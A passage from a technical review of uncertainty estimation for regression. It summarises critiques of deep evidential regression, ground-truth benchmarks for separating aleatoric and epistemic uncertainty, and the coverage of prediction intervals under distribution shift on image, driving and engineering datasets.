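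3. Once the width reaches about 3, ν and β fall together in a way that preserves the width. The errors are now small, so the penalty lowers ν only slowly.

How small ν becomes depends largely on the first few passes through the data. At x = 4 the curve reaches 64, so a network that starts by predicting zero has an error of 64, and the penalty lowers ν with a gradient of 2 × 0.01 × 64 = 1.28. After the network has learned the curve, only noise remains, so the average absolute error is 2.4 and the gradient is 0.05. Near x = 0, the error is about that small from the beginning. Meinert and colleagues conclude that DER's epistemic estimate measures how quickly the fit converged at each point.

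This may explain why the cubic test makes DER look better than it is. The largest early errors are at the two ends of the training range, next to the regions without data. If the network continues the downward trend in ν past those ends, its epistemic uncertainty is high where it should be. If the hardest part of the curve were in the middle of the range, the same mechanism would make epistemic uncertainty highest there, even with plenty of examples.

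Meinert and colleagues also added ν to a model whose NLL does not depend on it. The penalty then drove ν to zero, to within machine precision, even with a very small λ. In DER, ν can be traded against β, which makes the split arbitrary but also slows the fall of ν and keeps it from reaching zero before training ends.

### Redefined measures and a pulse with uneven noise

Meinert and colleagues applied their own measures to the same 50 networks, using the width of the Student-t distribution for aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν for epistemic uncertainty. This brought the aleatoric estimate close to the true value of 3 inside the training range. Most of the pattern that DER had reported as epistemic now appeared in the aleatoric estimate.

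The width also includes spread from the network's uncertainty about the function, and in these experiments it greatly overshot the true noise wherever that uncertainty was high. On the indoor depth images from the original DER paper, the width and DER's original epistemic estimate were nearly the same, and 1/√ν was less useful than either for finding inaccurate pixels. This similarity probably arises because the squared width and the epistemic variance differ only by the factor α/(α − 1) when ν is far below 1, so they rank pixels almost identically if α hardly varies.

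The cubic test has the same noise everywhere, so it cannot show whether noise affects the epistemic estimate. Meinert and colleagues therefore built a second problem, in which the function is zero except for a pulse of height 1 and width 0.005, centred on x = 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the centre and 0.1 to the right. A small network cannot fit such a narrow pulse, so a good epistemic estimate should rise equally on both sides of it.

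With DER's usual penalty, the epistemic estimate was asymmetric because it included some of the noise. The penalty is proportional to the absolute error, which even with a perfect prediction is on average ten times as large on the right, so the penalty's pull on ν is also ten times as large there. Meinert and colleagues then used their Gaussian loss, which divides each squared error by the predicted variance. The epistemic estimate became symmetric on average and the aleatoric estimate improved, though results still varied between runs.

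On the cubic problem, the Gaussian loss gave average estimates similar to DER's, but its estimates varied much more from one run to the next. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that neither the new measures nor the new loss solves the underlying problem, and they recommend treating DER as a heuristic that users should validate for each application.

### Comparison with 100 retrained networks

The pulse test can show that an epistemic estimate has the wrong shape, but it can't show whether the estimate is the right size. Jürgens and colleagues tested the size by comparing evidential outputs with the reference distribution from retraining. Their main experiment is on classification, with a regression version in an appendix.

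For regression, Jürgens and colleagues used the same cubic curve and noise, with training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. To estimate the reference distribution, they drew 100 training sets and trained an ordinary mean-and-variance network on each. The evidential networks had the same single hidden layer of 32 units, but output the four NIG parameters. They trained some of these with the type of NLL used in DER and others with a loss that averages over plausible Gaussians, using each loss with and without a penalty.

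The evidential networks predicted the mean about as well as the ordinary ones, but did not reproduce the spread. With the loss that averages over Gaussians, the distribution of the mean shrank towards a single point, as expected from the theory, and adding a penalty did not produce the right spread. With DER's NLL, the result depended on the random initialization. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points and found large differences in the learned parameters. Because the training data were identical, these differences cannot reflect how much can be learned about the function from the data.

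In the classification experiment, a penalty made the 40 runs agree much more closely, but their distance from the reference distribution stayed fairly large for penalty weights from 0 to 0.5, in regions with and without training data.

The penalty in these experiments rewards a spread-out NIG distribution, whereas DER's own penalty multiplies evidence by error, so the regression results apply to DER's likelihood but do not test its complete loss. Meinert and colleagues did use the complete loss in their 50 runs, and the models also attributed too little of the spread to noise.

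### Recovering a known amount of noise

Physicists know how much noise to expect from many scientific instruments, so an aleatoric estimate has to match a specific number. *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) tested whether DER and deep ensembles can produce such estimates on two simple tasks, predicting points on a straight line and predicting the total brightness of simulated 32 × 32 pixel galaxy images. The targets ranged from 0 to 2, and their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

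They added the noise to the target in half of the experiments, and in the other half they added it to the input and calculated its effect on the target. For an image, independent noise with standard deviation s in each of the 1,024 pixels gives their sum a standard deviation of √1,024 × s = 32s. Two tasks, two places for the noise and three noise levels made 12 experiments for each method.

The ensembles had ten networks trained with beta-NLL. For DER, Nevin and colleagues adopted the repairs by Meinert and colleagues, which divide the error in the penalty by the width of the Student-t distribution and use that width as the aleatoric estimate. The results therefore apply to this repaired DER, not the 2020 version.

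Both methods gave higher estimates when the noise was higher. Nevin and colleagues counted an experiment as calibrated if the average estimate differed from the true noise by no more than the standard deviation of the estimates across test inputs. By this rule, ensembles were calibrated in 7 of the 12 experiments and DER in 2. DER mostly overestimated low noise and underestimated medium and high noise. Both methods did worst on images with high noise in the pixels.

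These counts are a poor measure of the size of the errors. A method whose estimates vary widely passes more easily than one whose estimates are consistent but slightly off. The target value is also debatable for noisy images. A network that has learned what galaxies look like can give less weight to pixels that contain only background, and so predict the total brightness more accurately than by adding up all the pixels. The remaining uncertainty is then below 32s, so an estimate below 32s could be correct. The experiments with noise in the target do not have this problem, and DER passed only two of those six.

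Another approach is to stop training the mean and the variance together. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, do this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network to predict the mean, with a constant variance.
2. Keep this mean fixed and train a second network on its squared errors. If the mean is right and the noise is Gaussian, each squared error follows a gamma distribution whose average is the noise variance.
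3. Keep this variance fixed and train a Bayesian network, which gives a better mean and an epistemic variance.

Steps 2 and 3 can then alternate, and the user keeps the round in which the data are most probable under the model. Repetition matters because step 2 assumes that the mean is already accurate. If the true noise variance is 9 and the first network is off by 2, the squared errors average 9 + 4 = 13, and the second network treats the extra 4 as noise. A better mean from the Bayesian network removes some of this excess. If the first network instead overfits, its squared errors on the training data are too small, and the second network underestimates the noise.

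Yi and Bessa knew the noise in two of their datasets. One comes from their own simulations of materials that deform permanently, with noise that varies over time. The other contains photographs of faces with several labels each, so the disagreement between labels shows the noise. They report that the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty and also improves the predicted mean. They could directly check only the aleatoric estimates, because neither dataset includes a true value for epistemic uncertainty.

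### A target for epistemic uncertainty

A benchmark from August 2026 supplies such a value. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, start from all the functions that remain plausible after somebody has seen the training data, weighted by their posterior probability. This reference posterior depends on how the data arose and not on the model under test. The epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is its expected squared distance from these functions:

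epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − their average)²

Wizgall and colleagues call the second term the deployment gap. Adding the noise variance gives the total, which they call the posterior risk.

Suppose that, for one concrete recipe, the plausible functions give an average strength of 40 MPa with a variance of 2. A network predicts 43 MPa, and the true function gives 42.5 MPa. The table compares three definitions.

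| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the plausible functions | 2 | 2 |
| Squared distance from the true function | (43 − 42.5)² | 0.25 |
| Both terms of the posterior risk | 2 + (43 − 40)² | 11 |

The first definition does not reflect how badly the network fits the data. The second gives a low value for a lucky guess, even though nobody could have known from the data that the guess was good. The third avoids both problems and also includes errors that all retrained networks share, which the reference distribution used by Jürgens and colleagues omits.

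The third definition sets a high standard for a model, however. If a network could predict the size and direction of its own error, it could correct its prediction, so at best it can learn where such errors tend to be large. Wizgall and colleagues therefore also report results for the other two definitions.

To calculate the reference posterior, they kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as concrete, wine and diamonds, and replaced the targets with artificial ones. Each task works as follows:

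1. Select between 336 and 4,771 training inputs, depending on the dataset.
2. Draw a true function at random from a known prior.
3. Add Gaussian noise of known variance to its values.
4. Apply Bayes' rule with the same prior and the known noise, and store 1,000 functions from the resulting posterior.

The posterior is correct by construction because the last step uses the same prior that generated the true function. To check the computation, Wizgall and colleagues confirmed that the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true function 90% of the time.

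The simulations used Gaussian processes, sums of 200 decision trees and small Bayesian networks as priors. The noise was constant, rose smoothly, peaked in two separate regions or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the fifth of the data farthest from the centre. This gives 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 conditions, each repeated ten times.

### Which methods came closest

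Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods, including DER, dropout, deep ensembles, Laplace approximations, Gaussian processes and boosted trees. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true uncertainty across test inputs. The average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, which was easier to estimate.

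Two methods came closest on both. The first uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. The second, a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network whose layers cannot stretch distances by more than a set factor. Both methods have some of the Gaussian process's sensitivity to distance from the data.

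DER and direct epistemic uncertainty prediction were the two worst methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty under all three priors. Direct prediction uses a second network to predict the squared error of the first, then subtracts a noise level. With only one target per input, that level has to be constant, so the method assigns high epistemic uncertainty to regions where the noise is high.

DER failed despite tuning. For every method and condition, Wizgall and colleagues tried 30 configurations, which for DER included values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3. They chose the configuration with the best NLL for the total uncertainty on held-out data, as an ordinary user would have to. Like DER's own likelihood, this criterion cannot distinguish a correct split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from an incorrect one.

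For every method, the epistemic estimates tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than they tracked the full posterior risk. The estimates thus left out much of the error from the methods' own poor fit.

The ensembles' scores need an upward correction because Wizgall and colleagues used only ten networks per ensemble, but 128 runs for dropout. A variance calculated from ten predictions is so noisy that the rank correlation could reach only about 0.7 even if the predictions were perfect, compared with 0.97 for 128. The limit is lower still for the usual ensemble of five, which may detect large differences in epistemic uncertainty but will often misorder inputs whose uncertainty is similar.

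### How far the two estimates move together

If a method's estimates of noise and ignorance always rise and fall together, it has not separated the two. But some correlation is correct, because a function is harder to learn where the data are noisy. In the benchmark, the noise and the variance of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation from the correlation between each method's estimates and call the difference excess entanglement.

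| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Excess, against variance of plausible functions | Excess, against posterior risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with DER's outputs | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| DER | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| Pair of Gaussian processes | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

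The boosted trees in the first row predict DER's four parameters and use its penalty plus a second one. Their aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the inputs identically, so the epistemic estimate added no information about which inputs were more uncertain. DER's epistemic variance is its aleatoric variance divided by ν, and in these trees ν varied too little to change the ranking.

Uncertainty estimates can have low entanglement and still be poor. The deep ensemble had less entanglement than the pair of Gaussian processes, but its epistemic estimates were less accurate. Random numbers used as epistemic estimates would be useless, even though they would have almost no correlation with the aleatoric estimate.

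### Sensitivity to modelling choices

The rankings of methods did not depend much on how Wizgall and colleagues set up the tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for epistemic uncertainty was 0.98 between the two ways of covering the input range, 0.94 among the four noise patterns and 0.81 among the three priors. Methods did better when the true function resembled their assumptions. Tree-based methods, for example, had an average rank of 9.0 when the true function was a sum of trees and 12.8 otherwise.

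The network's design mattered more. An ordinary network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones. Spectral normalisation, which SNGP uses to limit stretching, makes this less likely. When Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other neural methods and retuned them, all eight preserved the relative distances between nearby inputs much better.

The benefit depended on how a method estimates epistemic uncertainty. For four methods that use a single network's features, including DER and the Laplace approximation, the estimate's rank correlation with the true value rose by 0.10 to 0.11. Penalising large weights, a more common way to constrain a network, raised it by at most about half as much. Ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions, did not improve, and SWAG got worse. The Laplace approximation gained more where distances were better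 preserved, but DER did not, so the reason for DER's gain is unclear. DER's squared error also fell by about half.

The correlation between the two uncertainty estimates can also depend on the form of the output. A network can output a Gaussian's natural parameters, two numbers from which the mean and variance follow, instead of the mean and variance. Some researchers prefer this because it stabilises training. In the benchmark, using natural parameters raised the correlation for a deep ensemble from 0.36 to 0.53, but dropout and SWAG did not show the same effect. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that the increase may occur because the mean is then one of the outputs multiplied by the variance, so the same disagreement about that output produces more disagreement about the mean where the noise is high.

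### From simulated data to deployment

A method can track the true uncertainty closely on one kind of data and still fail to detect another kind of unfamiliar data. Wizgall and colleagues trained all the methods on white wines, then compared their epistemic estimates for new white wines and for red wines. Most red wines differ greatly from white wines in their chemical measurements, and the methods that had done well in the benchmark distinguished the two almost perfectly. The pair of Gaussian processes gave a red wine higher uncertainty than a new white wine 98% of the time, while DER did so 48% of the time, no better than chance.

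They then kept only red and white wines at equal distances from the centre of the training data. These red wines still had unusual combinations of features, and with a Gaussian process as the prior, their true epistemic variance was 1.36 times that of the white wines. The deep ensemble's estimate rose by a factor of 1.49, while the estimate from the pair of Gaussian processes hardly changed and SNGP's fell slightly. The ensemble now recognised red wines best, though it was right only 67% of the time. This test used a single pair of datasets, with about 134 wines of each colour after matching, but it shows that the best method in a simulation may not be the best for the shift a user encounters.

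The simulations are also easier than practice in several ways. The noise is always Gaussian and independent between examples, whereas a misplaced sensor shifts many measurements together. The networks are small. The benchmark draws its true functions from known priors, which is impossible for real behaviour such as the ageing of concrete. These priors determine what happens beyond the training data, so a method that extrapolates smoothly does well if the true function is smooth.

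A failure in such easy conditions is more informative than a success. If DER cannot recover constant Gaussian noise on a one-dimensional curve with 1,000 examples, users have little reason to trust how it separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty on medical images. The benchmark scores methods by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the estimates, so a high score does not show that a method's intervals are wide enough. None of these simulations change the relation between input and target after training, as happens when a sensor ages.

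## Image benchmarks with real distribution shifts

In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues built a benchmark that measures the coverage of prediction intervals on images from new countries and hospitals, and on images whose target values fall in new ranges. They tested ten methods but not DER. Later papers have run DER and newer methods on some of the same images.

### Eight shifts and one procedure

Each dataset pairs images of 64 × 64 pixels with one number to predict. The training sets contain between 6,592 and 20,614 images.

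| Dataset | Number to predict | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | cells in a synthetic microscope image | 51 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells |
| ChairAngle-Gap | angle of a computer-drawn chair | 0–30° and 60–90° | 0–90° |
| AssetWealth | wealth of an area seen by satellite | one group of African countries | other African countries |
| VentricularVolume | volume of a heart chamber in an ultrasound image | after contraction (small) | before contraction (large) |
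| BrainTumourPixels | tumour pixels in a brain scan | random selection of scans | other scans from the same collection |
| SkinLesionPixels | lesion pixels in a skin photograph | Austria | Australia |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | cell-nucleus pixels in stained tissue | two collections | a third, from another institution |
| AerialBuildingPixels | building pixels in an aerial photograph | Austin and Chicago | West Tyrol in Austria |

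Because the cells and chairs are synthetic, Gustafsson and colleagues could also make versions without any shift, called Cells and ChairAngle. They made two more variants: Cells-Gap, which leaves out the middle of the range of cell counts, and ChairAngle-Tails, which leaves out both ends of the range of angles. These four bring the total to twelve datasets.

Every method uses a ResNet34, a common image network that turns a picture into 512 features. Five of the methods give an interval for every image:

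- Conformal prediction puts an interval of one fixed width around a single network's prediction.
- A plain ensemble uses only the disagreement between five networks that each predict one number.
- A Gaussian network outputs a mean and a variance.
- A Gaussian ensemble combines five Gaussian networks.
- Quantile regression trains a network to output the two ends of the interval. For the lower end of a 90% interval, a target below the limit costs 19 times as much as one equally far above it, so about 5% of targets end up below.

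The other five methods add a rule for rejecting images.

Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues used validation images, which come from the same source as the training images, to correct each method's 90% intervals. They measured how far each true value lay outside its interval, counting values inside as negative, and found the distance that 90% of the images stayed below. They then moved both ends of every interval outward by that distance. If it is 2, for example, an interval from 30 to 50 becomes 28 to 52. Every method therefore starts with 90% coverage on images from the training source, so a large shortfall on the test images suggests that the shift caused it.

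### Coverage on familiar and shifted images

The table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals on the test images, averaged over five repetitions.

| Dataset | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (no shift) | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells-Tails | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 52% |
| Cells-Gap | 64% | 68% | 66% | 71% | 64% |
| ChairAngle (no shift) | 91% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
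| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 66% | 75% | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| AssetWealth | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| VentricularVolume | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |

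All five methods were well calibrated without a shift, but none reached 90% coverage on any real-world dataset. Every method's coverage averaged between 76% and 80% over the six real datasets, so the choice of method mattered less than the dataset. Gustafsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated most of the tests with 80% and 95% intervals.

Overall coverage on Cells-Tails overstates how well the intervals work outside the training range, because half of the test images have cell counts within that range. If the intervals covered 90% of those images, that alone would contribute 45 percentage points to overall coverage. The Gaussian ensemble's 59% would then mean that it covered only about a quarter of the images outside the training range, and the plain ensemble would have covered about a tenth.

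Conformal prediction failed because the calibration and test images were not exchangeable. On the heart images, 90% of the validation errors were below 23.7, so every interval was the prediction plus or minus 23.7. But the validation images, like the training images, showed hearts that had just contracted. The test images showed larger hearts, and only 60% of the errors on them were below 23.7. The correction that Gustafsson and colleagues applied to the other methods has the same weakness, since it is also based on errors on images like those in the training set.

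*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem on the same heart images by drawing the calibration images from the shifted set as well. This makes them exchangeable with the test images and restores the guarantee. The remaining question is how narrow the intervals can be. To calibrate this way, a hospital would need some measured volumes from its own patients. Weighted conformal prediction, which Lawal and colleagues tested on engineering data, reuses the old examples instead.

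The size of the shift explains most of the differences between datasets. The brain scans come from a random split of one collection, and coverage there was close to 90%. In general, the more the prediction error grew between the validation and test images, the further coverage fell. Histology was the main exception, and the only dataset on which conformal prediction clearly did best. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why methods with variable widths did so badly there. On the validation images, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals averaged 1,109 pixels wide, compared with 994 for the conformal ones, yet they contained the true value for far fewer of the new hospital's images.

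How similar two places seem to a person is also an unreliable guide to coverage. For the aerial photographs, Gustafsson and colleagues also tried test images from Vienna and from Kitsap County in Washington State, which they expected to resemble the American training cities more closely than rural Tyrol does. Coverage showed no clear trend with expected similarity.

### Increasing the shift in steps

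Gustafsson and colleagues measured how coverage changed as the shift grew. For the cell images, they kept the training range at 51 to 150 and widened the test range in steps. For the chairs, they gradually added the missing middle angles to the test set. Coverage dropped at each step for all five methods.

This could happen simply because each step adds more unfamiliar images. The table shows the coverage of a hypothetical method that covers 90% of the images inside the training range and none outside it.

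| Test range (cells) | Share of images outside the training range | Coverage of the imaginary method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 0% | 90% |
| 37.5 to 163.5 | 21% | 71% |
| 25 to 176 | 34% | 60% |
| 12.5 to 188.5 | 43% | 51% |
| 1 to 200 | 50% | 45% |

The experiment therefore shows that users should expect lower coverage as unfamiliar cases become more common. It does not show how quickly the intervals become unreliable as an image's cell count moves away from the training range. Measuring that would require reporting coverage at each count.

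### Rejecting images unlike the training images

A model that cannot give a wide enough interval could still abstain. Gustafsson and colleagues tested two rules that compare an image's 512 features with those of the training images. The density rule fits a mixture of four Gaussians to the training features and rejects images with low density under that mixture. The nearest-neighbour rule rejects images whose features are far, on average, from those of the ten closest training images. A simpler third rule rejects images with a high predicted variance. Each rule's threshold is set to reject 5% of the validation images.

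The table shows results for the single Gaussian network. Each cell after the first results column gives the coverage among answered images, followed by the share of images answered.

| Dataset | No rejection | Density | Nearest neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% (54%) | 86% (57%) | 69% (69%) |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 89% (49%) | 87% (54%) | 65% (97%) |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 91% (65%) | 91% (67%) | 69% (98%) |
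| AssetWealth | 84% | 85% (94%) | 85% (93%) | 85% (93%) |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 75% (71%) | 74% (91%) | 75% (69%) |
| BrainTumourPixels | 87% | 88% (97%) | 89% (95%) | 88% (98%) |
| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 82% (85%) | 81% (93%) | 80% (78%) |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 60% (91%) | 61% (85%) | 59% (100%) |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 77% (65%) | 65% (84%) | 73% (71%) |

On the synthetic images, the density rule worked almost perfectly. With it, the network made predictions for about half of the Cells-Gap images, which is the share inside the training range, and coverage was restored to 89%. The predicted variance did not help there, since the network still made predictions for 97% of the images.

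On real images the density rule helped much less. It rejected 29% of the heart images and raised coverage by only two percentage points. These figures imply coverage of about 68% for the rejected images and 75% for the accepted ones. The corresponding figures for Cells-Tails are about 14% and 89%. The rejected heart images had unusual features, but this was a weak guide to whether the interval would contain the true volume. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better density models. Changing the number of Gaussians or neighbours made no consistent difference.

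They also used the Gaussian ensemble's disagreement as a rejection rule, which is the closest the benchmark comes to testing epistemic uncertainty on its own. On Cells-Gap, the rule rejected only 9% of the images, although half were outside the training range. On the heart images, it rejected 31%, and coverage of the rest fell from 80% to 76%. The rejected images were better covered, probably because strong disagreement also widened their intervals. Their errors may still have been larger, so the drop in coverage does not prove that the rule rejected the wrong images.

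The benchmark's main strength is that it measures absolute coverage under shifts that could happen in practice. Comparing methods only with each other could make the best one look safe even if it were unreliable. But the benchmark uses very small images and one network design. It also reports interval widths only for the validation images, so the results don't show whether the intervals widened too little under a shift or did not widen at all. The noise in the targets is unknown, so nobody can check the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty separately.

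### DER and newer methods on the same images

Yi and Bessa tested DER on eight of the twelve datasets while evaluating their own method, which learns the mean and the noise in turn. Two of those eight datasets contain real images. They again used a ResNet34, but with 95% intervals, which they calibrated by multiplying each method's predicted standard deviations by a constant that gave 95% coverage on the validation images. The last column shows an ensemble trained with their method.

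| Dataset | DER | Gaussian ensemble | Yi and Bessa's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (no shift) | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Cells-Gap | 69% | 75% | 82% |
| Cells-Tails | 56% | 56% | 59% |
| ChairAngle (no shift) | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| Skin lesions | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Aerial photographs | 77% | 86% | 90% |

DER was calibrated on familiar cell images but became as overconfident as the methods in the 2023 benchmark when the images changed, because its intervals widened far too little outside the training range. On Cells, its typical error was 5.6 cells and its average interval was 13.0 cells wide. On Cells-Tails, the typical error was 29.1 cells, about five times as large, but the average interval was only 14.8 cells wide.

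Yi and Bessa's ensemble had the best coverage of the three on most of the shifted datasets, but its coverage on Cells-Tails was only 59%. One Bayesian network, which they trained by sampling weights with noisy gradient steps, reached 85% on that dataset. But its intervals averaged 440 cells wide for images that contain at most 200 cells, so the higher coverage was of no practical use.

Yi and Bessa also plotted aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately on Cells-Tails. In the ordinary Gaussian ensemble, both rose outside the training range, although a shift in the inputs should raise only epistemic uncertainty. Their own method raised epistemic uncertainty, but they acknowledge that some of the increase may still have appeared as aleatoric uncertainty.

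Another approach uses image features that are not learned from the task's own data. *Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) puts a Gaussian process on top of fixed features and tests it on the skin, histology and wealth images. Some of the features came from large networks that other groups had trained on general photographs. Others came from a scattering transform, which applies a fixed set of wave-shaped filters at several scales and angles and averages the results. The filters are not fitted to the training images, so they cannot overfit them.

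With 1,000 training images per task, the Gaussian processes gave far better uncertainty estimates than an ensemble of five networks trained end to end on the images. On histology, the NLL was 0.82 with scattering features and 11.00 for the ensemble. A trivial baseline with the same interval width for every image scored 1.33. The ensemble was more accurate than the baseline, with a typical error of 475 pixels compared with 635, but its overconfidence gave it a worse NLL. On the wealth data, the best NLL was 0.92, with features from a pretrained network, compared with 7.77 for the ensemble.

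Fichera and colleagues then gave an ensemble of small networks the same scattering features as the Gaussian process. On the skin images, the ensemble had a slightly lower error (512 pixels versus 543) but a much higher NLL (18.6 versus 1.34), so better features alone did not remove the overconfidence. The Gaussian process's sensitivity to distance from the training examples probably helped, as in the simulations. These experiments used much less data than the 2023 benchmark, so the ensembles' scores may be unusually poor.

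### Depth from noisy photographs

In DER's original tests on NYU Depth v2, calibration was good and the more certain pixels had lower errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, used the same indoor scenes but added random noise of varying strength to each test image. They first rescaled each method's uncertainty on held-out data so that coverage within one, two and three standard deviations matched the Gaussian values as closely as possible.

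| Method | Within 1 (ideal 68%) | Within 2 (ideal 95%) | Within 3 (ideal 99.7%) | Rank correlation with error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 69% | 93% | 98.8% | 0.14 | 0.061 |
| Dropout | 70% | 90% | 96.5% | 0.26 | 0.065 |
| Ensemble | 70% | 93% | 97.6% | 0.47 | 0.184 |
| Hyperspherical mapping | 74% | 88% | 91.7% | 0.54 | 0.216 |

DER had the lowest calibration error, but its uncertainty was the worst at ranking predictions by error. On measurements of etched silicon wafers, DER again had the lowest calibration error, but its uncertainty tended to be slightly lower where errors were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.18. In both tests, the ensemble would have been better for identifying the worst predictions to discard.

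The new method in the last row splits a target into a magnitude R and a direction d, a vector that should have length 1. The uncertainty is R times the difference between the predicted direction's length and 1. For a target of (3, 4), the correct values are R = 5 and d = (0.6, 0.8). If the network predicts R = 5 and d = (0.54, 0.72), the direction has length 0.9 and the uncertainty is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The resulting prediction is (2.7, 3.6), and its error is also 0.5.

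Choi and colleagues prove that the score is close to a lower bound on the error when the predicted magnitude is nearly right. If the network had predicted R = 5.56 with the same direction, the prediction would have been correct, but the score would have been 0.56. Users cannot check whether the predicted magnitude is nearly right on new data without knowing the true magnitude. The method ranked errors best, but its coverage within three standard deviations was only 91.7% and its predictions were less accurate than the others'. The added noise is also an artificial shift, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on photographs from a different kind of building.

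### Objects around a moving car

A self-driving car has to estimate the position, size and direction of every object around it. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tests the uncertainty of these estimates on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. It uses two detectors, one that takes camera images and one that takes laser scans. Both detectors learn variances for position and size with the Gaussian NLL.

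Ensembles and dropout did very badly even on familiar scenes. Each run produces its own set of boxes, and a clustering step has to decide which boxes belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, this step often merged neighbouring traffic cones or barriers. The average gap between stated and actual coverage for position was 29% for the camera ensemble and 36% for dropout, compared with 4.4% for the single detector's own variance output. (A detector whose intervals never contained the true value would score 50%.)

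Beemelmanns and colleagues then recalibrated the single detector in two ways. The first rescales the variances separately for each type of object. The second also estimates how common an object's features are in the training data and adjusts the variance accordingly, within a fixed limit. They tested two kinds of shift. In one, they corrupted the sensor data in ten ways. In the other, they trained and calibrated the detector on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore. The table gives the coverage gap for position.

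| Test | Original variance | Rescaled | Rescaled with feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, familiar scenes | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Camera, corrupted images | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Laser, familiar scenes | 4.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Laser, corrupted scans | 6.4% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

For the camera detector, simple rescaling removed about 60% of the gap on familiar scenes but only 15% in Singapore. Feature density helped further in every shifted test, most clearly with corrupted laser scans but only a little in Singapore. This resembles the 2023 results, in which density worked much better on synthetic shifts than on real ones.

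The position scores also leave out the worst mistakes, such as a missed pedestrian or a box around empty road. They include only detections matched to a real object, which normally requires the predicted centre to be within 2 metres of the true one.

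## Engineering data: moving step by step beyond the training range

Engineers often know in which direction a model will leave its training data, such as toward older concrete, hotter weather or faster ships. In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues published a benchmark that moves the test data away from the training data in steps along such a direction. Earlier comparisons of prediction intervals for regression mostly used random splits, which make the test data resemble the training data. The benchmark omits DER, so it provides evidence only about Bayesian networks, ensembles, Gaussian processes, tree models and conformal methods.

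### Seven datasets, three levels of shift

| Dataset | Rows | Number to predict | Training data under hard shift | Test data under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | strength | up to 28 days old | older than 28 days |
| Energy | 768 | heating load of a simulated building | glazing up to 25% | glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | 9,568 | electrical output | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% of hours |
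| Yacht | 308 | resistance of the hull | lower speeds | higher speeds |
| Naval | 11,934 | wear of a ship's turbine | up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | 45,351 | remaining life | engines with compressor faults | engines with compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | 7,344 | carbon monoxide level | before 1 December 2004 | from 1 December 2004 |

At the lowest level, which has no shift, Lawal and colleagues tested on a random 30% of the training side. For the soft shift, they assigned each row to the training or test side at random, with a probability that depended on the shift variable. A concrete specimen of average age (on a logarithmic scale) had a 50% chance of becoming training data, compared with 18% at one standard deviation above the average and 5% at two. Both sides therefore cover all ages, but the test side contains mostly old specimens.

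Under the hard shift, every test point in the table's first five datasets lies beyond the training range, so the model has to extrapolate. For the jet engines and the air-quality sensor, the test inputs largely overlap with the training inputs, but their relation to the target changes.

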